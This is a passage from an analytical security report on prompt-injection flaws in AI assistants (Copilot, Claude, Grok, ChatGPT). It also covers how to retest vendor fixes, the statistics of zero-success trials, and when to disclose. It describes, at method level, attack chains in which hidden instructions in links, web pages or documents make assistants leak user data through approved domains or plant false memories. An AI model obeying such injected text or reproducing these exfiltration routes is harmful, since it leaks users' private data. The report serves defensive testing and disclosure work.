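The second and third steps would be bugs in any web application, and each has a standard fix. Microsoft can make an answer safe before the browser displays any of it, and it can stop Bing's service from acting as a relay or take Bing off the list. Varonis says the theft needed all three steps, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. If Microsoft fixed only the web bugs, a link could still make Copilot run a stranger's search and show the user a misleading answer.

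Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 and rated it Critical, but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists NVD's score as 7.5, whereas The Next Web lists 6.5 for both Microsoft and NVD. NVD may have revised its score, or one of the outlets may be wrong. The CVSS formulas would produce a one-point gap if both scorers treated serious data theft as the only harm but only one counted the victim's click as user interaction.

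SearchLeak's Critical rating is also odd because the attack needed one click, and Microsoft's published classification for bounty reports rates prompt injections that need a click only as Important. Microsoft gave the same rating to CoSnitch, which also needed one click. A researcher with a one-click attack could cite both as precedents for a Critical rating.

### CoSnitch

Varonis found CoSnitch partly by asking consumer Copilot how a link could run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Copilot replied that this was impossible. When asked why, it said that an undocumented setting had once allowed it but that protections had since disabled the setting. Varonis added the setting to a link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

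In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the injected prompt made Copilot search the accounts the user had connected to it. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. To get data out, the prompt had Copilot summarise a web page whose address contained the stolen text, much as in Reprompt.

Varonis also describes a second route, in which a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page and hidden text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's memory. The instruction remained even if the user changed their password, until they found and deleted it. In one example, the altered memory made Copilot tell the user that a known vulnerability posed no risk.

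Varonis presents CoSnitch as a way to steal data from enterprises, but Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-24301 lists the product as "Copilot Web", the consumer version. A company is at risk mainly if its employees connect work accounts to Copilot Web. Microsoft credits three people, including one of its own employees, with finding the flaw, so more than one person may have discovered it independently.

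Microsoft gave CoSnitch a CVSS score of 8.8, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It rated Scope as Unchanged for CoSnitch but had rated it as Changed for EchoLeak. The difference is hard to explain, because CoSnitch could read Gmail and Google Drive, which belong to another company. With Scope as Changed, CoSnitch would have scored 9.6, higher than EchoLeak's 9.3.

The repair took at least 230 days, from December 2025 to 18 August 2026. Fame Systems (2026) reports a partial fix in February, but this is unconfirmed. Neither Varonis nor Microsoft mentions one, and Fame Systems also misidentifies the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

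Microsoft says only that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. Such an instruction would make the next such flaw harder to discover, but anyone who had read about the setting could still use it. Microsoft more likely removed the setting, restricted what a prompt from a link can do, or both.

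### New bugs and failed patches

None of the five findings after EchoLeak clearly shows that a Microsoft patch failed. A patch fails if the old attack, or a slight variation of it, works again in the same product after the fix.

The diagram and preview leaks used features that EchoLeak didn't involve. They show that Microsoft added or kept ways to display active content without checking all of them for leaks. A company can repeat this failure of design review even if each patch works.

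CoSnitch affected the same product as Reprompt, began with the same kind of link and became public seven months later. But Varonis reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft's patch for Reprompt was public, so Microsoft was probably working on both at once. CoSnitch's later publication is therefore little evidence that it bypassed the Reprompt fix.

SearchLeak came after the Reprompt fix and affected the enterprise version of Copilot. In January, Varonis said Reprompt didn't affect enterprise customers. Five months later, it said it was surprised to find that the enterprise search page also followed instructions in a link. Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported problem. Here it either missed one or took several months to deal with it.

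The connection between SearchLeak and EchoLeak is more troubling. In both, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft domain, and a service there passed the stolen data on. Bing was on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. Once Microsoft knew that Teams could relay data, it had good reason to check every other domain on that list for similar services. Of these cases, this comes closest to an incomplete fix, although the lists vary between Copilot's websites and the search page's list may have been compiled separately.

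The memory findings are harder to judge. Rehberger had used an uploaded file to plant memories in consumer Copilot, and Microsoft reported a fix on 6 December 2025. Varonis did the same with a web page and reported it that month, but doesn't say when it ran its test. If the test came after 6 December, Microsoft had stopped injections in files but not in web pages. If it came earlier, both reports may describe the same flaw before Microsoft repaired it.

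### Claude's file-upload channel

Anthropic's Claude had a similar problem with an approved destination. Claude can run code in a sandbox to analyse files. In autumn 2025, the default setting on some plans let this code reach only a short list of sites, mostly ones that supply software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which developers' programs use to call Claude. The API can store files in the account whose key comes with the request.

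In October 2025 Rehberger reported that an injection could make Claude save private data to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account using the attacker's key. The network restriction worked as designed, because the data went to an approved server, but it didn't limit which account on that server could receive the data. This channel could also carry whole files at a time.

Anthropic first closed the report as a model-safety issue, then told Rehberger within a week that this was a mistake. The correction settled who should handle the report but left the channel open.

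In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor used the same channel to get a file out of Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer. PromptArmor published the attack two days after Cowork's release. In its demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential files and added a document that looked like helpful instructions for Claude. Hidden text in this document, a new entry point for the attack, made Cowork upload a file to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it.

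Oasis Security described a third attack in March 2026. It started with a link that opened Claude with a prompt already filled in, as in Varonis's attacks on Copilot. Part of the prompt was invisible to the user, who saw an ordinary request and pressed Enter. Claude then collected information from earlier conversations and uploaded it through the same API. Oasis also found an ordinary web bug on Anthropic's site that forwarded visitors to any address, so a malicious advertisement could look like a genuine link to Claude.

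When Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the problem of invisible text in links and was still working on the other issues. That fix protects users from such links, but not from injections in documents or web pages. Five months after Rehberger's report, Anthropic had fixed an entry point he hadn't used, while the route he had reported for getting data out was apparently still open. It is unclear whether Anthropic has closed it since.

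A rule in code could close this particular route by making the sandbox refuse any request to Anthropic's API that carries a key from outside the user's own account or organisation. This would inconvenience few people, since few need to upload files from Claude's sandbox to a stranger's account. The SharePoint sites and customer-run domains on Microsoft's lists raise the same problem, because if outsiders can open accounts on a service, approving its domain also approves them.

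## How to test whether a fix holds and what to claim for it

A good retest changes one part of the attack at a time, using the tester's own accounts and invented data. After Anthropic's repair, for example, a tester who only replayed Oasis Security's link would have seen the attack fail, even though Claude could apparently still upload files to a stranger's account. To discover this, the tester would have had to keep the upload step and deliver the instructions to Claude another way.

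### The retest in order

Take the inbox leak in which an email makes an assistant find a bank statement and open a link with the account number in its address. The vendor says it has fixed the problem. A tester can check this in six steps:

1. Replay the reported email in fresh sessions, with the original settings.
2. Test reworded versions that use the same disguise and the same link.
3. Keep the link as the exit, but put the instructions somewhere else, such as a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page.
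4. Return to email as the entry point and try other exits, such as an image or a reply.
5. Give a person or a program a stated number of attempts to find anything that works, revising the attack after each failure.
6. Repeat a smaller version of these tests after every model update.

| Step | What the tester can claim if nothing succeeds | Level of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The reported email no longer works | Instance |
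| Reworded versions | Emails of this kind rarely or never work | Technique |
| Other entry points, same exit | Opened links no longer leak data from the entry points tested | Route |
| Other exits, same entry point | Emails of this kind can't use the tested exits either | Several routes |
| Adaptive tester | Finding a working attack takes more than the stated budget | The techniques and routes that the tester tried |
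| Repeat after an update | The earlier claims still hold for the new model | The same as in the repeated steps |

None of these steps can show that the vendor has fixed the whole class of vulnerabilities, because failed attacks are weak evidence about attacks nobody tried. A claim about the whole class needs an argument based on the product's design. For example, if code prevents an assistant that has read a stranger's email from searching files or sending anything, an engineer can inspect that code and use the tests to catch mistakes in it.

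Before replaying the attack, the tester should check that the assistant opens the email and can still do ordinary work. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a broken mailbox connection for a fix. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by always placing the hostile text in the material the model read.

It also helps to record how far each attempt got in the attack chain. If the assistant searches for the bank statement but then can't open the link, the hijack still works and the vendor has only blocked that route for sending data out. The fourth step then deserves the most trials. Radware's ZombieAgent was in effect a retest of this kind. OpenAI's rule against altering links held, but the assistant could still leak data through its choice of which links to open. If the assistant ignores the email, the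 vendor has probably changed the model or a classifier, and rewording and adaptive testing matter more.

Finders should hold back some of their reworded emails when they report. A vendor may train its classifier on every example it receives, and those examples can't then show whether the classifier recognises new ones. The finder can send the rest after the retest.

The last step is easy to skip because a newer model seems safer. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, so upgrading the model can weaken a fix even when the fix itself hasn't changed.

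### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the tester sends 60 reworded emails and none succeeds. If each email has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. For *n* trials,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an attack fails in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 4.9%. An attack with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 60-trial tests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, 5%.

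| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are one-sided bounds. The two-sided method used earlier for success counts would give 6.0% for 60 trials, so testers should say which method they used.

A tester who sends six emails ten times each learns a good deal about those six but not much about other wordings. Even if none of the six ever succeeds, up to 39% of similar emails could still work at least once in ten tries. For testing a technique, sending 60 different emails once each is far more informative than sending six emails ten times each.

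The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. The 4.9% from sixty rewordings of one disguise doesn't apply to an email with a different disguise, because the sample couldn't have included one. The 0.1% from 3,000 rewordings would be a tighter bound, but still only for the original disguise.

A benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, shows how much a test result can depend on the sample of attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of being compromised within 15 attempts, based on 1,130 attacks written by people for public contests. By September the benchmark had 1,804 attacks and nine more scenarios, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, gave Opus 5's figure as 4.8%.

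Part of that increase may instead come from Anthropic's ordinary safety classifiers, which the September test also included. They send some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, whose figure in July was 5.5%. Even so, the change within two months shows that 2.0% was not a fixed property of Opus 5.

### How Google and OpenAI attack their own models

Google's automated attacker searches for a single piece of text that works on many victims. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues invented 2,000 conversations, each containing a different secret, such as a passport number. The attacker revises its text using some of these conversations, and the researchers test the best version on 500 conversations it didn't use. An attack counts only if Gemini calls the function that sends the secret out.

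In every setting, at least one of three search methods found an injected text that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no injection defences. Each method produced fewer than 20 candidate texts, though refining a text took 25 to 50 queries per step. The rates don't describe the publicly available Gemini 2.0, which had additional guardrails.

The 500 conversations vary the victim but not the attack. If one text failed in all 500, the upper bound on its success rate would be 0.6%, but the result would put no bound on the next text's success rate. This is why Google keeps searching for new attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. It also trains newer models on the attacks it finds. Shi and colleagues say this training makes a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They don't claim true robustness,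 because nobody can list all possible attacks.

For its Atlas browser, OpenAI trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the draft several times before finalizing it. It has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

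OpenAI's December 2025 post doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rates before and after it retrained the agent, so readers can't tell whether the update halved the risk or reduced it a hundredfold. OpenAI does say that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which is more candid than most security-fix announcements.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced another automated attacker, trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI says its latest models had done so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement. A vendor in that position needs a stronger attacker to learn from its own testing.

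### Anthropic's published success rates

Anthropic publishes much more detail, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Its coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. These are results from the July and September cards, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. "Safeguards" here means the protections Anthropic adds specifically against injection.

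| Model and task | Attacker | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed set of contest attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed set of contest attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding (September) | Shade | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios | 11 of 40 |
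| Opus 5, computer use | Shade | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | Attacks by professional testers | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios | 0 of 129 |

Fable 5.1 looks almost immune in the first two rows and quite vulnerable in the third. On coding tasks, the fixed attacks compromised it 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, whereas 9.26% of Shade's individual attempts succeeded. Shade's larger number of attempts can't explain the gap, since its 9.26% is the success rate for a single attempt. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, which evidently made it a far better attacker.

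The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. With safeguards, 2.05% of Shade's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). The per-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who gets one try, and the per-scenario rate to an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking and risk being detected if they try 200 times. That is a fair reason to think the Shade results overstate the risk. But Gray Swan ran the trained attacker unchanged against the new models, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

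The most striking result is that none of the 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims much more than this result supports. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23% per attempt. But the ten attempts in each scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count scenarios. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts could still be as high as 2.3%.

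According to the September card, the attacks in its browser test came from testing Opus 4.7, an older model. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had designed them to beat Opus 5 or its safeguards. The result is still good evidence that the safeguards help. They also stopped every attack on Mythos 5, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded without them.

Comparisons between companies need an outside tester. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that makes such comparisons. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against injection, with a 2.3% chance of compromise within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these are 15 different attacks,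 so the figures don't measure the risk from someone who keeps revising one attack. Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker itself and controls the findings, though it also supplies the tool that Anthropic uses.

All these rates measure how well a model or product resists injection in general. A vendor still needs the retest to show that it has fixed a particular reported vulnerability, because the attacks used to measure the rates may not have included the reported technique.

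### What outsiders can't check

A finder who repeats an attack after a server-side fix can see whether it still works, but not why. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The prompts tell the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. It lists protections such as filtering prompts and separating outside content from the user's instructions, but doesn't say whether any of them explains those cases.

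The finder can at least check whether failed replays are due to chance. If the email originally worked 70% of the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance in about one of every 400 runs of five. If it worked 20% of the time, that would happen in about a third of runs, and the finder would need 14 failures in a row to bring the probability below 5%. Ruling out chance doesn't prove that the vendor deliberately fixed the vulnerability. If the attack stopped because of an unrelated model change, the vendor may have no reason to preserve the effect.

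It can be hard to tell which model answered. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's classifiers sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to Opus 4.8, so someone who tests Fable 5.1 on a coding task may often be testing the older model. Professional testers can get such details wrong too. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in previous system cards had used extended reasoning because the default in Anthropic's API had changed.

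A fix can also stop working later. A vendor might loosen a classifier after complaints about blocked mail, or replace the model, without telling anyone. Replaying the attack every month takes little effort, but it reliably detects only an attack that succeeds often. Five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success if the attack works half the time again, but only a 23% chance if it works 5% of the time.

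The vendor is in a much better position to test a fix, because it can add the reported attack and its variants to a set of automatic tests and run them before each release. Finders should ask whether it has done so. A yes is better evidence than a statement that the reported attack no longer works today, although finders still have to take the vendor's word for it.

### Wording an advisory

Suppose the vendor in the inbox example has stopped its assistant from opening links while it handles email. A typical short advisory might read:

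> Fixed: an information-disclosure vulnerability in Mail Assistant. Customers do not need to take any action.

The following version, with invented details, is more useful:

> On 12 October 2026 we stopped Mail Assistant from opening web addresses while it processes email. Before this, an outsider's email could make it open an address containing data from the user's mailbox. Code on our servers enforces the new rule, so customers have nothing to install. We tested the rule with 300 differently worded instructions in emails, attachments and calendar invitations, and none got data out through a link. We also tested whether instructions in emails could send data out through images or replies, with 60 attempts each, and none succeeded. A tester who could revise the attack after each failure failed in all 200 attempts. We did not test connected third-party apps. The assistant may still follow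 instructions hidden in an email. Those instructions could make a summary false or send data out by a route we did not test. Customers with confidential mail should require approval for outgoing messages and consider disconnecting third-party apps. We ran these tests on 13 October 2026 with model version 4.2. We will repeat them after each model update and add the results to this page.

An administrator can act on the longer version, which names the route the vendor closed and the untested apps but doesn't include a working attack. The warning about remaining risk also fits Microsoft's advice that developers design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. An administrator who reads only "fixed" has no reason to plan for successful injections.

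If the vendor had only updated a classifier, it would have to claim less in the first paragraph. It could write: "We updated our filter to recognise emails like the one reported. This makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the assistant can still open links." Many vendors would be reluctant to publish the last clause, but without it customers may assume that this kind of attack is no longer possible.

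Dated entries would also help when a vendor fixes a flaw in stages. They could have settled whether Microsoft partly fixed CoSnitch in February 2026, as one outlet reported.

Finders who publish their own advisories usually can't confirm what the vendor changed, so they should report what they observed. They could write, for example, "The email succeeded in 35 of 50 trials on 2 September and in none of 50 on 14 October. The vendor says that the assistant no longer opens links while it processes email. We have not verified how it enforces this, and we tested no other ways for data to leave."

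## When and how much to publish

A finder with an accurate advisory still has to decide when to publish it and whether to include the attack email. Software security has long-standing customs for both decisions, but they only partly fit prompt injection because they rest on the expectation that somebody will eventually remove the flaw.

### The deadlines finders inherited

CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that rule, which applies even if the vendor has no patch or workaround. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as active exploitation, an especially serious or trivial threat, or a repair that requires changing an established standard. It tells vendors its plans and will negotiate another date when necessary.

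Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team publishes its technical report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). Google added the 30 days in 2021 to give people time to install patches, according to *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021).

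ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, sets out how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories. The parties decide how many days to wait before publishing.

CERT/CC's disclosure rule applies whether or not a fix is available. This makes sense if people can protect themselves once they know about a vulnerability, for instance by switching off a feature. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes CERT/CC's position as a balance between disclosing everything immediately and never disclosing anything.

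Project Zero's 30-day wait between a fix and publication of the details suits hosted assistants badly. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, argues that a flaw is fixed for users only once they have downloaded and installed the update. The vendor of a hosted assistant installs the fix for everyone, so users don't need a month to install it themselves. A finder can still use some of that time to retest the fix and to let other vendors check their own products.

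Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well when the fix is a classifier update. With an ordinary patch, the details lose most of their value to attackers as people install it. But if a vendor has only trained its filter to recognise the reported email, the published email remains a good starting point for the next attack, however long the finder waits. The finder therefore needs some other basis for deciding whether to publish the email's text.

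The usual exceptions also need interpretation. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats secrecy as pointless once there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw, and tells everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever advice they have. People have been exploiting prompt injection as a class since 2022, so if that counted as evidence, no report could stay private. The sensible test is whether attackers are using the reported technique or route. Outsiders will rarely know, because the evidence is mostly in the vendor's logs.

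When a vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to alert affected parties downstream, according to its guide *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It starts planning publication 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, so the vendor can't gain time by staying silent.

Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has also been testing early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a similar list for AI assistants, because they already assume that such flaws exist. The list would also leave a public record of flaws that vendors fix on their own servers without telling anyone.

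### Bargury's argument for open sharing

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security vendor Zenity, thinks the whole custom is wrong for most prompt injections. His April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fix prompt injection. Whatever an agent can do for its user, it can do for an attacker who takes control, and vendors choose how much of that risk to accept.
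2. Blocking one successful prompt does little for users, because somebody will find another, often on the same day.
3. Calling the flaw "fixed" gives defenders false confidence and hides the vendor's choice.
4. Finders should therefore share successful injections openly, as the industry shares malware. Users can't make informed choices, and vendors won't hold back risky features, unless people see vivid examples of what can go wrong.
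5. Private reporting still has a place when the flaw is in the agent's architecture, since a vendor can make a risky choice without realising it.

The first premise is right about prompt injection as a class. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted in Willison, 2025). But vendors can close particular routes. After OpenAI removed two permissions from ChatGPT's page preview, no rewording of the attack could restore them.

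Bargury allows for this in his fifth step, and the exception covers many findings. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ShadowLeak all combined hostile text with a route for sending data out of the product, which the vendor could close. By his rule, the researchers were right to report them privately. Open sharing would apply mainly to findings that show only that a certain wording works.

His second premise holds for attackers who revise their text after each failure, but a filter update can stop many of those who merely copy a published attack. The vendor must have the email before the copiers do for this to work. Reporting privately and publishing after the filter update makes that possible, while immediate publication lets copiers use the attack before the filter can block it.

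The third premise is hard to dispute, given how often vendors have announced complete fixes without describing them. But it is a stronger argument for honest advisories than for publishing attack text. A vendor that writes "the assistant may still follow instructions hidden in an email" corrects the false impression that the fix is complete without giving anyone a working example.

The comparison with malware has several problems. Security companies usually find malware already in use, so sharing a sample gives the attackers behind it nothing new, while a researcher's injection may be unknown to attackers. Companies can also share a malware file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without containing it, and Bargury himself mentions hashes. A hash is nearly useless for an injection, because changing one word changes the hash and the text may work just as well. Anyone who runs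 antivirus software can benefit from a shared malware sample, but ChatGPT users can't add a filter to ChatGPT. Open sharing is more useful to companies that build their own agents and can change the defences around them.

Few people would reconsider connecting their mailbox to an assistant after reading about an "information disclosure" vulnerability. A video of the assistant sending a bank statement to a stranger might persuade them, and the finder can blur the email.

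### What a delay buys

The case for delay depends on how many attackers would find the same flaw on their own. Several cases suggest that rediscovery is common. Riley Goodside posted about GPT-3's weakness four months after Preamble had reported it. Microsoft credited three people with finding CoSnitch, and OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the name-lookup problem itself. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often rediscovery happens, but they are evidence against keeping a finding private for a year.

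A simple model separates the facts that matter. Suppose that, while a finding stays private, attackers who discovered it themselves harm *a* people a day. Publication raises the attempts that would otherwise succeed to *b* a day, but warned users protect themselves, so a share *s* of those attempts fails. Publishing before the fix does less harm per day than waiting if

*b*(1 − *s*) < *a*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* = 2. If printing the full email raises *b* to 20, the warning has to stop more than 90% of attacks for publishing to be worthwhile. If the finder describes the danger but withholds the email, *b* might rise only to 3, and the warning has to stop just over a third. Whether a warning can stop that many depends on the product. A user can disconnect Gmail from an assistant in a minute, but a company whose support desk is built around an assistant can't easily switch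 it off.

The calculation changes if the vendor has no plans for a fix, because waiting has no end date. Suppose nobody heeds the warning, but publicity gets the vendor to act within 14 days. Publishing the description would then result in 3 × 14 = 42 victims, as many as 21 days of silence. Publishing the full email would result in 280, as many as 140 days of silence. Nobody has measured these quantities for prompt injection, and a different guess about copying would change the answers a lot. Still, withholding the email's text reduces *b* in every version of the model and barely weakens the warning.

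### Four publications compared

Radware published ShadowLeak with a full example email after OpenAI marked it resolved. Wu and colleagues published their study of email agents while the flaws were still open. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* and Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) came out without an agreement with the vendor.

| Finding | Time from report to publication | State of the flaw | What the finder withheld |
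|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | At least 77 days | Marked as resolved | Little; the example email is public |
| Email agents | Not stated | Unfixed | The 16 CVE identifiers |
| ChatGPhish | 30 days | Report closed as a duplicate, no announced fix | Nothing; the attack text is public |
| Grok leak | 78 days | Still working the day before | The working attack text |

Radware's choice follows the traditional pattern, and OpenAI's rule against altering links had blocked the route for getting data out. The email could still be useful to someone with another way to get data out, because the rule didn't stop the hijack itself. By 2026, OpenAI evidently didn't consider the text very dangerous, since it used recognisably the same email as an example in its own post.

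Wu and colleagues withheld the identifiers of unrepaired products, which probably protected users only slightly. Their technique worked against every application they tested, so an attacker has little need for a list of 16. The users of those products lose the most, because they can't look up whether theirs is affected. The researchers could instead have published general advice, such as requiring approval before an email agent sends or deletes anything, and released each identifier when its vendor shipped a repair.

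### ChatGPhish

Permiso, which sells identity security, including for AI agents, found that text added to a web page could change what ChatGPT displayed when a user asked it to summarise the page. In one demonstration, ChatGPT summarised a software project correctly, then added a false security alert with a live link. In another, it displayed a QR code, which a user would open on a phone, where the desktop computer's protections can't check the address. In a third, loading an image sent the user's IP address, some browser details and the time to the attacker's server. None of the demonstrations took anything from the user's conversation or mailbox.

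Permiso reported this through Bugcrowd on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a revised report with more steps and screenshots on 1 May. OpenAI first classified the revised report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion of the impact on 7 May and published on 29 May. Counted from the first report, CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period would have ended on 13 June, and Project Zero's 90-day period on 28 July.

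OpenAI's position is known only from those labels, as Permiso reports them. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment for *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) and promised to add any response, but the article contains none. OpenAI may have chosen "not applicable" because its link rules exist to keep conversation data out of web addresses, and Permiso's images didn't carry any. It may also have considered a misleading summary with a link too minor, since the user still has to click.

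Permiso couldn't tell from the duplicate label alone whether OpenAI was already working on a repair or had rejected the earlier report as well. A finder in this situation should ask which it is and when the earlier report arrived, because a second finder has no reason to start a new disclosure period. If the vendor won't say, publishing a description after 30 days is defensible.

Publishing the complete text is harder to defend. Screenshots were enough to show ChatGPT users that they should treat links, alerts and QR codes in a summary as if they came from the page itself. A skilled attacker could probably have written similar text in an afternoon, so publishing it helped unskilled attackers most.

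### The Grok leak

Adversa AI's attack began when a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise a web page. The page held instructions in a form that an input filter couldn't read but that Grok could recover with its own code tool. Grok then treated the recovered instructions as its own output and opened a web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. It did this without the user's approval and without any visible warning.

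Adversa AI reported its attack on Grok to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's HackerOne programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August, got no answer, confirmed on 19 August that the attack still worked, and published its findings the next day. This was more than a month after CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline would have expired and 12 days before Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) both reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data.

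xAI's view of the finding is missing from the public record. SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to questions, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. An earlier case gives some idea of how the company has handled such reports. In 2024 Johann Rehberger reported a leak of Grok users' messages, and his demonstration stopped working a few weeks later. He found a bypass, and three consenting users reproduced it at the first try. But xAI closed the ticket and said the flaw had no practical impact, as he writes in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

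Adversa AI seems to have been right to publish a warning, since two messages had gone unanswered and the leak needed no mistake from the user. It withheld the working text and removed the attacker's address from its screenshots, but it explained the method in enough detail that a competent programmer could probably rebuild the attack.

Its advice was also aimed at companies that build or run agents, and its own product provides several of the controls it recommends. It says the product stopped the same chain in a coding agent. Ordinary Grok users could have benefited from a simpler tip, which was to open a new chat before asking for a summary. Because the leak took prompts from the current conversation, this should have limited what the attacker received.

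Adversa AI never reported the technique to Google, although a version of it made Gemini produce content it normally refuses. Google's bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, and researcher Rony Utevsky told The Register that the data theft didn't work on Gemini because its code tool couldn't reach outside websites. The success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer anyway, and Adversa AI couldn't tell whether a filter or a new model was responsible. A finder can still send the vendor a short private note about a flaw that its bounty excludes. Google would then have learned about the gap in its filters before publication.

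### When several vendors share a flaw

A technique that works on one assistant often works on others, so whoever finds it may have to deal with companies that fix it at different speeds. HashJack, a technique from the security company Cato, hid instructions in the part of a web address that browsers don't send to the site. It affected Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Google regarded the result as "expected behaviour", according to Belshaw's post on a personal blog, *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*.

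Suppose three vendors share a flaw. One fixes it on day 30, the second needs until day 80, and the third declines to act. If the finder publishes on day 30, attackers can use the details against the second vendor's customers for 50 days. Publicly criticizing the third vendor before day 80 has much the same effect, since any useful description of its flaw also describes the second vendor's. The finder can avoid both problems by giving all three vendors the same publication date at the start. Day 90 would suit this case. If there are dozens of vendors, CERT/CC can take over the correspondence.

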